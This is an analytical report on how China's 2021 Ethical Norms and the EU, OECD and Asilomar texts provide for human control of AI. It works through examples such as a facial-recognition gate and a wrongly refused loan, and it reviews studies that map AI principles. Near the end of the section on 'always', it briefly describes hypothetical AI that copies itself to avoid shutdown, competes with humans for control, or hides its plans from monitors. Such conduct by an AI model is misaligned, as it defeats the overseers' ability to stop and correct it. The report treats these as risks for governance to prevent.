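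The second is the right to choose whether to accept services that AI provides. The teacher could refuse to register her face, but that does little for her unless the compound has another way in, and Article 3(4) doesn't require one. Article 3(2) helps somewhat, because it calls on suppliers to respect and help vulnerable groups and to provide alternatives as needed. Under it, an elderly woman recovering from surgery would have a good claim to a key card instead.

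This right also depends on the AI providing a service. A courier whom the gate's camera films and flags as suspicious isn't receiving one, so it's unclear what he could refuse.

The third is the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time. It suits chatbots best. If the teacher calls the property company about the gate and an automated assistant answers, she can hang up. But she would still be outside, and the clause doesn't entitle her to speak to a person instead.

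The fourth, the right to halt the operation of an AI system at any time, is the strongest power in the text. The Chinese principles of 2019 had nothing as clear. Unlike the previous two, this right also affects other people. The teacher's refusal to use the gate affects only her, while halting it affects everyone who lives there.

The last part is to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). This is an outcome, and the article doesn't make anyone responsible for achieving it. The first four parts might contribute to it, but they don't guarantee it. For example, everyone could have the right to halt an AI system while nobody knew how to do so.

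### Humans as the responsible party

Article 3(5) calls on everyone to uphold the principle that humans are the ultimately responsible party (最终责任主体). It also calls on them to clarify the responsibilities of everyone involved, set up ways of holding people accountable, and not avoid investigations.

In *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策*, published the same autumn, the Chinese scholars Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu (2021) gave a philosophical argument for treating AI as a tool, not a subject, which supports this position. They accepted that today's AI can behave much like a person in some situations, but argued that the capacity to bear responsibility depends on free will, which AI lacks. They cited Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*, which starts from free will, and limited their argument to the current stage of AI.

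As an example of a threat to people's lives, Zhang Zhaoxiang and colleagues cite a self-driving Uber car that hit and killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. They write that the sensors had not failed, and that Uber had designed the software to ignore obstacles it classed as leaves or plastic bags, because constant braking would make passengers uncomfortable. If they are right about the cause, it makes little sense to blame the car for its designers' choice.

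Article 3(5) rules out blaming the machine, but it is less useful for deciding which humans to blame. Suppose a gate fails to recognise a teacher and leaves her outside for 40 minutes on a January night, and she falls ill. The technology firm and the property company could both accept that humans are responsible, yet the firm could say that the company should have kept a guard on duty, and the company could say that the firm's software should have recognised her.

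Someone can also be held responsible for something they can't control. For example, a guard who can't open an automatic gate by hand could stand beside a woman who is locked out and later be blamed, even though he had no way to let her in.

### What suppliers, users and officials should do

Article 16 gives suppliers a duty to uphold users' right to refuse AI. They should tell users clearly that a product contains AI, label its functions and limitations, and provide a simple, easily understood way to use or leave the "AI mode" (人工智能模式). They also must not create obstacles to the equal use of AI.

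The word "mode" suggests that the product also works without AI. The gate, for example, might have a button for switching to key cards. But leaving the AI mode doesn't undo what the AI has already decided. If the gate has put the teacher on a list of suspected intruders, she stays on the list even after she switches to a card.

Under Article 17, suppliers should prepare emergency procedures and plans for compensating losses, monitor their systems, and respond promptly to feedback. They should also be ready at any time to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system "in accordance with laws and regulations", to reduce losses and avoid risks.

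Of the specific duties, this one comes closest to making the right to halt a system work in practice. When the teacher phones at midnight, someone at the technology firm should be ready to help the property company override the gate. But the supplier only has to assist, and the article doesn't specify who should decide to intervene. "Relevant parties" could mean the property company, the police or the teacher herself. Because the article refers to laws and regulations, the police or a regulator are probably the easiest to identify as relevant parties, since their legal powers are clearer than the teacher's.

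Under Article 19, users, including organisations that buy AI, should respect the right of others not to use an AI product or service. This protects the teacher better than Article 3(4) because it gives the property company a duty towards her. A company that removed every card reader and told residents they could move out if they disliked the cameras would struggle to argue that it had respected that right.

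Article 22 adds that users should learn the skills they need to operate AI, including how to handle emergencies. The company might, for example, teach the night guard to open the gate by hand.

Unlike these other duties, those in Article 7 directly limit official power. Under the article, people who manage AI should define their responsibilities and the boundaries of their power, follow set conditions and procedures when they use it, and respect privacy, freedom, dignity and safety. It prohibits improper uses of power that infringe the lawful rights and interests of people and organisations.

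The norms would restrain officials more clearly when they regulate AI than when they use it to watch people. A district office that writes rules for facial recognition, or inspects the compound, is managing AI, so Article 7 applies. A police bureau that buys the same cameras to follow people is using AI, so it comes under Articles 18 to 22. Those articles ban unlawful and malicious uses and require respect for other people's rights, but unlike Article 7, they don't require the police to define the boundaries of their own power.

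### What two English versions change

The two English versions of the norms differ from each other, and from the Chinese, in the words that matter most for control. They are CSET's translation and the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *The Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, China*, which AGORA reproduces in full. The institute's website apparently belongs to the research centre directed by Zeng Yi, a member of the committee.

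| Chinese | Close to the literal sense | CSET | AI Ethics and Governance Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 充分自主决策权 | Full power to decide for oneself | "fully autonomous decision-making rights" | "full power for decision-making" |
| 随时中止 | To suspend at any time | "to terminate ... at any time" | "to suspend ... at any time" |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | Always under human control | "always under human control" | "always under meaningful human control" |
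| 最终责任主体 | Ultimately responsible party | "ultimately responsible entities" | "ultimate liable subjects" |

The difference between "suspend" and "terminate" is the clearest case. 中止 (*zhongzhi*) means to stop something partway, and Chinese lawyers use it for a lawsuit that a court puts on hold and may resume. The usual word for "terminate" is 终止, which is pronounced the same way. Translating 中止 as "terminate" therefore overstates the power. Under the Chinese text, someone could switch off the gate while an engineer looks for the fault, but wouldn't gain a right to have the compound remove it.

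The power to pause a system may be more useful than the power to scrap it, since people will be readier to use it. But the norms don't require anyone to fix the fault before restarting the system, so the property company could turn the gate back on five minutes later.

"Meaningful", which is not in the original, has the opposite effect and makes the provision look stricter. Suppose the night guard has a stop button but no screen, so he can't tell whom the gate has refused or why. The gate is arguably under human control in the Chinese sense, because he can stop it, but it's much harder to call that control meaningful. An English reader might conclude that the committee had set a standard for the quality of control.

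The translator may have added "meaningful" because "meaningful human control" is a familiar phrase in the international debate on autonomous weapons, and English readers would expect it. Given the apparent link to Zeng, the word could also reflect what one of the committee's members thought the Chinese meant. In either case, the Chinese text is the official one. The addition would not make the requirement much clearer anyway, because Green found that policies calling for meaningful human involvement never define "meaningful" precisely.

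News reports, more than translators, made a third change, from "humans" to "users". Article 3(4) gives the rights to 人类, which means humans or humankind, but Verdict, a business technology site, reported that the norms focused on "enhancing user autonomy". The committee used a different word, 用户, for users in Article 16, which requires suppliers to keep users informed and let them opt out.

The teacher could insist that the gate stop if users held the rights in Article 3(4). But if humankind holds them, the clause mainly sets people above machines, and any person with authority over the gate can exercise those rights on everyone's behalf. The teacher would then have no more right to stop the gate than the company's director, and probably less.

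That reading fits some parts of the article better than others. The rights to refuse a service and to leave an interaction only make sense for individuals, since humankind as a whole can't end a conversation with a chatbot. The provisions on halting a system and keeping AI under control could apply to individuals or to people collectively. Much of the uncertainty about Article 3(4) arises because the sentence uses one subject for all four provisions.

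Both English versions commit people to respecting "human rights", and the Chinese text uses 人权, the standard term. The wording had been a problem in the committee's 2019 principles, where the Chinese was the vaguer 权益.

### Loss of control in Chinese standards

Eight months before the norms, the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued guidelines on preventing ethical risks from AI. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates them to 5 January 2021 and reports that they are for organisations and individuals who research, design, make or deploy AI. Like the norms, the guidelines are organised by stage, with measures for research and development, design and manufacture, deployment, and use.

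The risk that matters most for human control is loss-of-control risk (失控性风险). *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (CCID, 2025), from a state research institute, defines it as the risk that AI's behaviour and effects go beyond what humans have preset, understand and can control. The paper does not attribute this definition to TC260, but it lists the TC260 guidelines and the Ethical Norms together as compliance references for companies, one level below laws and ministry rules.

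CCID includes two different problems in the category. The first is that people lose the ability to control AI, for example because a system that keeps learning becomes unpredictable. The second is that people's own abilities and independence decline as they hand over their thinking to software and develop what CCID calls "algorithm superstition" (算法迷信). A guard has this second problem if he could open the gate with a button but won't let in a teacher he has known for ten years because the screen identifies her as a stranger.

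The definition is hard to apply because it lists three conditions without making clear whether a system is out of control when it fails one of them or only when it fails all three. If failing one is enough, most modern AI is out of control, since nobody fully understands how a large neural network reaches its results. If a system has to fail all three, the gate counts as under control as long as the guard can open it, however bad the result is for the teacher.

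There is still no settled Chinese definition of loss of control in AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) states that Chinese writing had none, although CCID had published one eight months earlier. The glossary proposes that a system is out of control if it doesn't run according to the goals that humans intended, or if humans can't effectively supervise it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, this definition is stricter and clearer than CCID's.

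TC260 has kept working on the subject. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reported growing concern about loss of control in a new Chinese standards roadmap. TC260's newer guidelines on the ethics and safety of AI applications advise people not to rely blindly on AI and to retain human judgement, according to *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (Mok, 2026).

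### What "always" would require

The most serious objection to Article 3(4) is that it requires AI to be "always" under human control but gives no test for this. For example, if a property company employs no guard between 1 and 5 a.m., the article gives no way to determine whether the company's AI-operated gate is under human control at 3 a.m.

Whether the gate is under human control depends on what control means. If it means that someone could stop the gate, then the gate is under control, because the manager has a switch on her phone, although she is asleep. If it means that someone is watching, the gate is not under control. If it means that the gate does what its owners want, it is under control until the teacher comes home late and it doesn't let her in. The norms give no way to choose among these meanings, so the company can adopt the first and claim that it has never breached the article.

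Tsinghua CISS suggests borrowing two tests used in international law to decide whether a state controls an armed group or particular people. Under the "overall control" test, the state must organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, as well as finance, train, equip or support it. Under the "effective control" test, there must be proof that the state gave direct orders for the actions in question.

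The two tests lead to opposite conclusions about the gate. The property company chose, paid for and configured the system, so it has something like overall control at all times. It did not order the gate to refuse the teacher, so it lacked effective control over that refusal. Hardly any automated system could *always* be under effective human control, because the point of automation is that nobody has to order each action. The overall control test is easier to meet, but a company could meet it without ever looking at what the system does.

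It is also unclear who may halt a system that many people share. If every resident may halt the gate at any time, one person can leave the other 2,999 without a working entrance, although they have a right to accept the service. If only the property company may halt it, the right that the norms give to humans belongs in practice to one firm. The residents could vote, but having to wait for a meeting would largely defeat a right to halt the system "at any time".

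Stopping a system can also be dangerous. If the gate locks when it loses power, switching it off during a fire would trap people inside. Article 3(4) doesn't specify the state in which a system should stop.

One possible defence is that a list of principles shouldn't try to answer such questions. Facial recognition gates, chatbots and power grids need different stopping rules, and Article 24 invites others to write them. TC260's work shows how this can happen. TC260's draft *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a general guide to the safe use of AI that still refers to the January 2021 guidelines, would make "final control" over AI belong to humans and then lists concrete measures:

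- Where an AI application affects life or property, organisations should plan for one-click takeover by a person, a return to an earlier version, and emergency shutdown.
- Where it interacts with people in a physical space, there should be a way to shut it down that is easy to operate by hand.
- Somebody should be the person primarily responsible for safety, and the organisation should keep records of key decisions and operations.
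- Before retiring a system, its operator should make sure that those who depend on it have moved to something else, so that a sudden stop doesn't harm them.

Under the TC260 draft, the compound would need a manual release that the guard can reach and someone responsible for the gate's safety. The draft also distinguishes the organisation that runs a system from the people who use it, while the word 人类 ("humans") covers both. It seems to give the job of stopping the system to the operator rather than to users such as the teacher.

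This answer is reasonable but narrower than the norm. The draft calls for takeover and shutdown measures so that people can intervene quickly in extreme situations, while Article 3(4) provides a right to halt a system at any time. A teacher stuck outside a gate for 40 minutes probably isn't an extreme situation. The draft was out for comment in January 2026, more than four years after the norms took effect, and companies could define "always" for themselves in the meantime.

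Because of the word "always", a system that nobody can stop would still breach Article 3(4) on any sensible reading. Examples include a gate with no manual release and an AI that copies itself to other computers to avoid a shutdown. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Tsinghua CISS quotes, describes a future AI that acquires resources, replicates itself and competes with humans for control. The framework repeats the committee's phrase that AI should always remain under human control.

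With systems like these, being able to stop the AI may matter less than knowing when to stop it. If an AI hid its plans from the people monitoring it, an operator who could halt it at any time might not realize when she should.

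## What studies mapping AI principles show about human control

A mapping study collects many AI documents, assigns passages to themes (called coding), and counts which themes appear. Two of the best-known studies found human control or autonomy in 40% and 69% of their documents. In both, it was less common than privacy or fairness.

Much of the gap between those figures probably comes from how the researchers defined the theme. Definitions matter even more in a comparison with China, because Chinese drafters prefer the word "controllable", which researchers often put in a different category from "oversight" or "autonomy".

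### The newest counts

The most recent study, *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (October 2026), covers 13 texts by international bodies. Its researchers coded six of the texts by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appear in all six.

They also list the key concepts of each text. Human oversight is listed for the Council of Europe's AI convention and the EU AI Act, both from 2024, but not for the EU expert group's 2019 guidelines, although "human agency and oversight" is the first of the seven requirements there. So a theme can be prominent in a text without being listed. The convention and the Act are both binding law, but two texts are too few to tell whether oversight matters more in laws than in principles.

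*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) covers a much larger sample of 74 national AI strategies. These are mostly plans for research, skills and growth, but many contain principles. Ethical use of AI appears in 68 of the 74 (92%). Human rights appear as a goal in only 23 (31%), and respect for human dignity is a principle in fewer than 35.

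The two researchers call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence", meaning that governments adopt similar general language but differ on the specific commitments that would put it into practice. The study doesn't give a figure for human oversight. It also left out strategies that weren't in English, so it is weak evidence about China.

### Four studies of AI principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) carried out the first large study of AI principles. They found 84 documents through existing collections, Google searches and citations. One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and two then sorted the tags on ethics into 11 principles. Freedom and autonomy appear in 34 documents (40%), compared with 47 for privacy (56%) and 68 for justice and fairness (81%).

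Human control is not one of the 11 principles identified in "The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines". The closest is "freedom and autonomy", but it also includes consent, choice and empowerment. A document could count towards that principle because it asks companies to get consent before they collect data, even if it gives nobody power over an AI system's decisions. The paper mentions oversight mainly as a method, for example for avoiding harm or making systems more transparent.

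None of the 84 documents came from China. The team read English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and stopped collecting on 23 April 2019, a month before the Beijing principles came out. That cut-off also excluded the OECD principles, although a later review lists them as part of the sample.

Jessica Fjeld, a lawyer at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, led *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the most useful of these studies on human control. In the center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020), she recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about a new set of principles every other day. She recognised some of the vocabulary each time but wondered how similar the sets really were.

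"Principled Artificial Intelligence", a 2020 study led by Jessica Fjeld, coded 36 documents on AI principles and found eight themes. "Human control of technology" appeared in 25 of the documents (69%), which tied it with the promotion of human values as the least common theme. Privacy appeared in 97% and fairness in all 36. The sample included at least one Chinese document, a 2018 white paper on AI standards.

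Yi Zeng, who later led the drafting of the Beijing principles, took a more automated approach. In *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) searched 27 principle sets for keywords on ten topics. They chose the first keywords by hand, then used software trained on news articles to find other words and rank them by similarity of meaning. They cut each list at the first word that clearly meant something else. For "fairness", this method added words such as "fair" and "unfair". They counted a set as covering a topic if it contained any of the topic's keywords.

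"Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles" places "human control", "under control" and "controllable" under safety, next to "test" and "verification", so it reports no separate share for human control. One of the 27 sets of principles it covers is Chinese. This set, the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, was on the website of co-author Yi Zeng's institute.

The engineering body IEEE recommended that AI "should always be subordinate to human judgment and control". Zeng and his colleagues quoted this as an example of a perspective unique to one organisation. They also criticised existing principles for being too centred on humans and proposed "harmonious" design that considers both people and future AI. The following year, the Chinese expert committee, of which Zeng was a member, called for harmony between humans and machines.

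*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is the largest of the four studies. It covers 200 documents from 37 countries, mostly from two online collections, one of which was the expanded version of Zeng's. Team members each coded a share of the documents, and one person then reviewed all the coding. They sorted the principles into 17 groups, and privacy and fairness were among the five most common.

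One study of 200 documents groups autonomy with freedom, democratic values and "technological sovereignty", meaning a country's ability to produce its own technology. Of the 58 American documents, 38% included something from this group. Eleven of the 200 were Chinese, and five of those came from academic institutions.

| Study | Documents | Closest category to human control | Share | Privacy | Fairness | Chinese documents |
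|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, 2018 | 27 | Part of safety | No separate figure | No percentage | No percentage | 1 |
| Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | 84 | Freedom and autonomy | 40% | 56% | 81% | 0 |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | 36 | Human control of technology | 69% | 97% | 100% | At least 1 |
| Corrêa and colleagues, 2023 | 200 | Freedom, autonomy, democratic values and technological sovereignty | 38% (US documents only) | About 69% | Top five | 11 |

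Human control or autonomy was less common than privacy and fairness in every study that measured all three. The shares in the table don't show a rise or fall over time, because each study counted something different.

All four studies are also poor evidence about China. The two with the clearest percentages include hardly any Chinese documents. In the largest, Chinese documents make up only 5.5% of the sample, though China published more AI research papers than the United States in 2019 (about 102,000 compared with about 74,000). Corrêa and colleagues suggest that the languages they could read and a lack of representative databases may explain the low share.

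### Three kinds of human control

Fjeld's team divided human control into three sub-themes. Suppose a university uses software to mark 900 entrance essays, and it fails a candidate who wrote hers as a dialogue, a form the software has rarely processed.

- *Human review of a decision.* She can ask for an examiner to read the essay and change the mark.
- *Opting out of automated decisions.* She can ask for an examiner from the start, so the software never marks her essay.
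- *Other human control.* This covers everything else, from specific powers to vague statements. Examiners might be able to stop the software when they notice that it is failing every dialogue, or the university might simply promise that admissions will remain under human control.

The candidate would probably prefer the first. Opting out helps only if she knows about the software beforehand and suspects it will give her essay a low score. The third could help everyone who wrote a dialogue, but only if an examiner notices the problem, and a vague promise might not help anyone.

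A document needs only one of the three to count towards the 69%. If one university's document offers reviews, opt-outs and a way to stop the software, and another's only promises "human control", each counts once.

### Coding five texts

The table below applies Fjeld's three sub-themes to five texts. The coding is this report's own, not her team's. It uses a broad standard and a strict one for each sub-theme:

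| Sub-theme | Broad standard | Strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | People can challenge, audit or give feedback on what a system does | Someone affected by a decision can have a person reconsider it |
| Opting out | People have some choice about using AI or giving it their data | Someone affected can refuse to deal with the AI |
| Other human control | The text calls for human control or controllable systems | People can intervene in a running system or stop it |

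The results show the highest standard that each text meets:

| Text | Human review | Opting out | Other human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Broad | Strict | Strict |
| OECD principles, 2019 wording | Broad | Neither | Broad |
| China's Governance Principles, 2019 | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| China's Ethical Norms, 2021 | Broad | Strict | Strict |

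By the broad standard, all five texts (100%) include human control. Only the EU guidelines and China's Ethical Norms (40%) meet the strict standard on at least one sub-theme, and no text meets it on all three.

Using the 2024 edition of the OECD principles would also raise the 40% to 60%, because its clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems meets the strict standard for other human control.

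Several cells in the table are judgement calls. The OECD text, for example, doesn't require anyone to consider a challenge, but a coder might reasonably think a challenge implies that someone will hear it. In that case, the OECD principles would meet the strict standard for human review, and the EU guidelines probably would too, because they call for users to be able to challenge a system where possible.

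Another coder might discount conditional provisions. The EU guidelines offer the option of human contact only where fundamental rights require it, so they would meet only the broad standard for opting out. China's Ethical Norms would then be the only one of the five texts to meet the strict standard. This change favours China, while the first favours the EU and the OECD, and both are defensible.

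However, no reasonable coding of these five texts separates the Chinese ones from the others. China's Ethical Norms have the same results as the EU guidelines, and its Governance Principles have the same results as the Asilomar principles. A study that included only China's 2019 text would easily miss this.

### How counting can exaggerate agreement

Broad categories are the most obvious problem. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, a government that wants to make its own computer chips and a candidate who wants a human examiner could both count toward autonomy. The team merged similar principles partly to keep the list manageable. A principle got its own category only if documents cited it more than ten times and it didn't fit another category. The team also warns that "human-centredness" is often a catch-all for anything people value.

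Most of these studies also record only whether a theme is present. Faveri and Bhasin scored each strategy 1 if a theme appeared and 0 if it didn't, so a passing remark counts as much as a chapter. Keyword searches can also mix up different meanings of the same word. Zeng and colleagues point out that "race" refers to an arms race in the Asilomar principles but to ethnicity in a trade union's principles.

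Even a clearly named theme can contain opposing positions. Corrêa and colleagues cite two documents on privacy from Fjeld's study. India's discussion paper argues that people must understand data collection well enough to consent to it. China's 2018 white paper mentions that AI can obtain more information than people have agreed to share. Corrêa's team take this to mean that a breach of consent wouldn't undermine privacy, but the white paper may be describing the practice without approving of it.

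Translation creates errors, especially in the coding of Chinese documents. Corrêa's team read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish, so they relied on translations of Chinese documents. The English versions of China's 2019 and 2021 texts differ in several words about control, so a coder's result can depend on which version they read.

Finally, the documents borrow from one another, so their agreement is not independent. Jobin and colleagues count the Asilomar principles, the AI4People framework and the EU guidelines as three documents, but AI4People drew on the Asilomar principles, and the draft of the EU guidelines drew on AI4People. Counting both the G20's and the OECD's principles would mean counting nearly the same sentence about human determination twice.

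Some organisations also appear more than once in the same sample. The 84 documents include three annual reports by the AI Now Institute and two versions of the IEEE's guidelines. Faveri and Bhasin count an updated national strategy as an additional one. This makes sense for tracking change, but it gives countries that revise their strategies more weight in the totals.

There is some evidence that European ideas reach China. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* examined Chinese academic papers, 110 of which cited ethical guidelines. Forty referred to the EU expert group's guidelines, 37 to Asimov's laws of robotics, and only 21 to China's 2019 Governance Principles. Chinese scholars clearly knew the European text well, but that doesn't prove that the drafters of the Ethical Norms took anything from it.

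### How counting can miss agreement

Counting themes can also make agreement look weaker than it is, because researchers may file the same idea under different ones. Jobin and colleagues treat the ability to challenge a decision, seek redress or reverse an outcome as part of justice and fairness. Fjeld's team would treat a right to have a person reconsider a decision as part of human control.

Jobin and colleagues cite six documents that call for a way to appeal or challenge decisions. Two of them, Australia's ethics framework and the principles of the trade union federation UNI Global Union, aren't among the 26 documents cited in their discussion of freedom and autonomy. The Asilomar principles aren't among the 26 either, even though principle 16 is titled "Human Control". The researchers counted 34 documents under freedom and autonomy, so some or all of these three may be among the eight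 they didn't cite there. But a document with a clause on human control could easily be missing from the 34.

Their category of non-maleficence, which means avoiding harm, includes "non-subversion", the title of the Asilomar principle on people who control advanced AI. Their responsibility category includes the question of whether humans must always be the ones ultimately responsible for AI. China's Ethical Norms and UNESCO's recommendation both closely connect ultimate human responsibility to human control.

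Zeng's keywords create the opposite bias. The hand-picked list includes "controllable", "under control" and "human control", but not "oversight", "agency" or "determination". The list therefore suits the Chinese texts, which often use "controllable", much better than the EU and OECD texts. The software may have added some of the missing words, but any word it added would still have counted as a safety term.

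Some studies can't find human control because the researchers chose their categories before reading the documents and didn't include it. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) reports that Attard-Frost, Ríos and Walters examined 47 guidelines in 2023 for fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency (FAST). This is a reasonable way to study those four principles, but it can't show how common human control is.

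### The case for convergence

The researchers acknowledge most of these problems. Jobin and colleagues warn that their corpus may be skewed towards English, and they report that no principle appears in all 84 documents. They also found that the documents differ widely on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to implement them. Corrêa and colleagues say that their 200 documents are a small fraction of the global picture and that coding involves subjective judgement.

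Jobin and colleagues think there is real convergence because five principles each appear in more than half of the documents they reviewed: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. Freedom and autonomy is not one of the five, as it appears in only 40%. Public bodies and private companies produced similar numbers of the documents, so the agreement isn't limited to one sector.

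Later studies found that much the same principles were most common. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) found accountability, privacy and justice each in 77% of a smaller sample. Corrêa and colleagues got similar results from more than twice as many documents as Jobin's study used. Their top five principles were the same in Europe and North America, but in Asia avoiding harm and doing good replaced accountability. The agreement between these studies is decent evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one team's choices, though the samples overlap.

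Borrowing may even support the case for agreement. In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025) argues that cultures develop shared ethics by responding to one another. He draws on Zeng's collection, which by then had more than 100 frameworks. On this view, agreement forms when, for example, a Chinese committee adopts an idea from a European text, so such borrowing doesn't make the count wrong. He doesn't expect everyone to mean the same thing by a principle such as fairness, only to recognise it as a question worth working on together.

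That is a fair reply to the objection about copying, because a government may copy a sentence that it really agrees with. But Younas relies on his own interpretive reading and gives no counts, and a shared question is a fairly weak test of agreement. Officials in two countries could both recognise that human control is important even if only one of them would let the candidate have her essay marked again.

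Younas lists ten themes on which the frameworks converge, including fairness, privacy, safety and human dignity, but not human control or autonomy.

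## Where the texts agree and differ, clause by clause

The texts agree most firmly that people, not machines, are responsible for what AI does. The EU guidelines, the current OECD principles and China's Ethical Norms also agree that someone should be able to step in when a running system goes wrong. The texts differ most clearly on whether people can challenge a decision about them. None of the differences neatly separates the Chinese texts from the others.

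### The texts side by side

The table shows who holds control, over what, by which power and under what conditions. The last two columns cover challenges to a decision and AI far more capable than today's. "No provision" means that the text leaves the matter open, though its drafters may have had an opinion. The G20's principles share a row with the OECD's 2019 text because their clauses on control are the same.

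| Text | Who? | Over what? | By which power? | Under what conditions? | Challenging a decision | Far more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | "Humans" | Which decisions to delegate | To delegate or not, and how | No provision | No provision | Five principles, including strict control of self-improving AI |
| EU guidelines, 2019 | Staff, managers, users, public enforcers | Single decisions, the system, its use | Intervene, monitor, override, decline to use | Less oversight calls for more testing | Users can challenge where possible; redress | A short passage outside the seven requirements |
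| OECD and G20, 2019 | No provision | No provision | "Human determination", as an example | Suited to the context and the state of the art | Information to support a challenge | No provision |
| OECD, 2024 | No provision | The system, including its misuse | Agency and oversight, as an example; override, repair, decommission | Suited to the context; for override, a risk of undue harm or undesired behaviour | Information to support a challenge | No separate provision |
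| Beijing principles, 2019 | Developers; users | The system; users' data and services | Improve controllability; revoke data or a service | Continuous effort; "unexpected circumstances" | No provision | Research on superintelligence; "strategic designs" |
| Governance Principles, 2019 | Individuals, for their own data; otherwise no provision | The system; personal data | Assess and control safety; make choices about data | Gradual improvement | No provision | Research on more advanced AI |
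| Ethical Norms, 2021 | "Humans"; users; "relevant parties" | Services, interactions, whole systems | Refuse, leave, suspend, intervene | "At any time"; control "always" | No provision | No separate provision |

The "Who?" column has the vaguest answers. The OECD defines AI actors as those who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, including organisations that deploy it, and expects them to put safeguards in place, but it doesn't specify who gets to use the safeguards. People who are only affected by a system count as "stakeholders" but not as AI actors.

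### One refused loan

Suppose a bus driver asks his bank for €12,000 to repair his roof. Software rejects his application within seconds because his credit file contains an unpaid debt that belongs to another man with the same name and date of birth. A software firm built the system and the bank runs it. No one can enforce these texts, so under them the driver can only quote a clause to the bank and hope it agrees to act.

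The driver wants to know why the bank refused him and wants someone to correct the mistake. The OECD's 2019 text is the best one for getting an explanation, because it would let him ask for plain information about the factors behind the refusal. He would learn about the debt and could reply that it isn't his. Under the 2024 revision, the bank should still give him information that lets him challenge the refusal, but it could claim that a plain explanation wasn't "feasible and useful".

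The current OECD text also calls on AI actors to keep datasets and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries. The bank should therefore be able to find out which file the debt came from, but neither version requires anyone to change the decision.

The EU guidelines come closest to providing for a correction. According to the European Commission's summary, organisations should explain an AI system's decisions in a way that suits the person concerned, and there should be adequate and accessible redress. The summary doesn't specify what form redress should take, so the driver could get a corrected file and a new decision, or an apology and €50.

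Two of the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar principles might help him, but neither fits well. Principle 12 gives people a right to access, manage and control "the data they generate", but the other man generated this debt. Under principle 7, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm. Losing a loan may count as harm, but the principle doesn't entitle the person harmed to be told the reason.

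He could ask about the system's risks and withdraw his own data under the two Chinese texts of 2019, but the bank would still have another man's debt and the driver would still have a leaking roof.

The Ethical Norms would help the applicant more before he applied than after the refusal. Under them, the bank should tell him that it uses AI, explain the software's limitations and give him a simple way to leave the AI mode, so a person might assess his application from the start. After the refusal, the most useful clause for him is in Article 17, which says suppliers should respond promptly to users' feedback. This is the closest the three Chinese sets come to a complaints procedure, but the bank could respond promptly and still uphold the refusal.

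A loan officer at the branch has known the driver for years and suspects a mistake. The EU guidelines give her the clearest role if the bank has chosen human-in-the-loop oversight, because she then sees the refusal before it takes effect. Whether she may reverse it depends on how much discretion her managers allow.

The loan officer could argue that a decision by a person is the only safeguard the OECD's 2019 text names. Since 2024 she could also cite the OECD's clause on overriding, but it refers to overriding a *system*. The EU clause, which *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces, refers to overriding "a decision made by a system". She needs the EU's version if she wants to approve one loan, because taking the whole system out of service for that would be drastic.

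Under the Ethical Norms, she could claim that humans have full power to decide, though her director could make the same claim and refuse. Under Article 21, in AGORA's copy, people who find technical safety or security flaws while using AI are also expected to report them and help solve them. If a mix-up of credit files counts as such a flaw, she should report it.

The Asilomar principles and the two Chinese texts of 2019 give the officer almost nothing to ask for.

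Most of these clauses make demands on the bank, but the bank can also make demands on the software firm:

- Under Asilomar principle 9, it could ask the firm to accept some moral responsibility, since the principle is about designers and builders.
- Under the EU guidelines, it would need evidence from the firm's tests, and more of it if no loan officer reviews the refusals.
- Under the current OECD text, it could ask the firm to cooperate in managing risks. In 2019 it could already ask for help in explaining the refusal.
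- Under both Chinese texts of 2019, it could ask for software that people can trace and audit, though the Governance Principles expect this only gradually.
- Under Article 15 of the Ethical Norms, the firm must not sell products that fall short of quality standards, and under Article 17 it should be ready to help with an intervention. Article 18 gives the bank a duty in return, to evaluate the software before using it.

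The mix-up has affected 300 other customers, so the banking regulator has reason to investigate. Under the EU guidelines, it could ask for any access it needs for oversight within its mandate. The Ethical Norms count supervision and inspection as management of AI, so they apply to the regulator directly. Article 8 calls for systematic risk monitoring and an early warning mechanism, and the regulator could probably cite Article 17 to get the firm's help in stopping the software.

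The OECD text gives the regulator much less. The OECD recommends that governments review their regulatory frameworks and assessment mechanisms, but the purpose is to encourage innovation and competition. The bank's traceable records could still help answer a regulator's inquiry. Neither of the 2019 Chinese texts names a regulator to audit the software, and the only audit in the Asilomar principles concerns court decisions.

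### Agreements that survive the loan case

Every text places responsibility for AI on people or their organisations, so the bank could not satisfy any of them by telling the driver only that the computer made the decision. This agreement mostly rules out an excuse that few people would defend in public.

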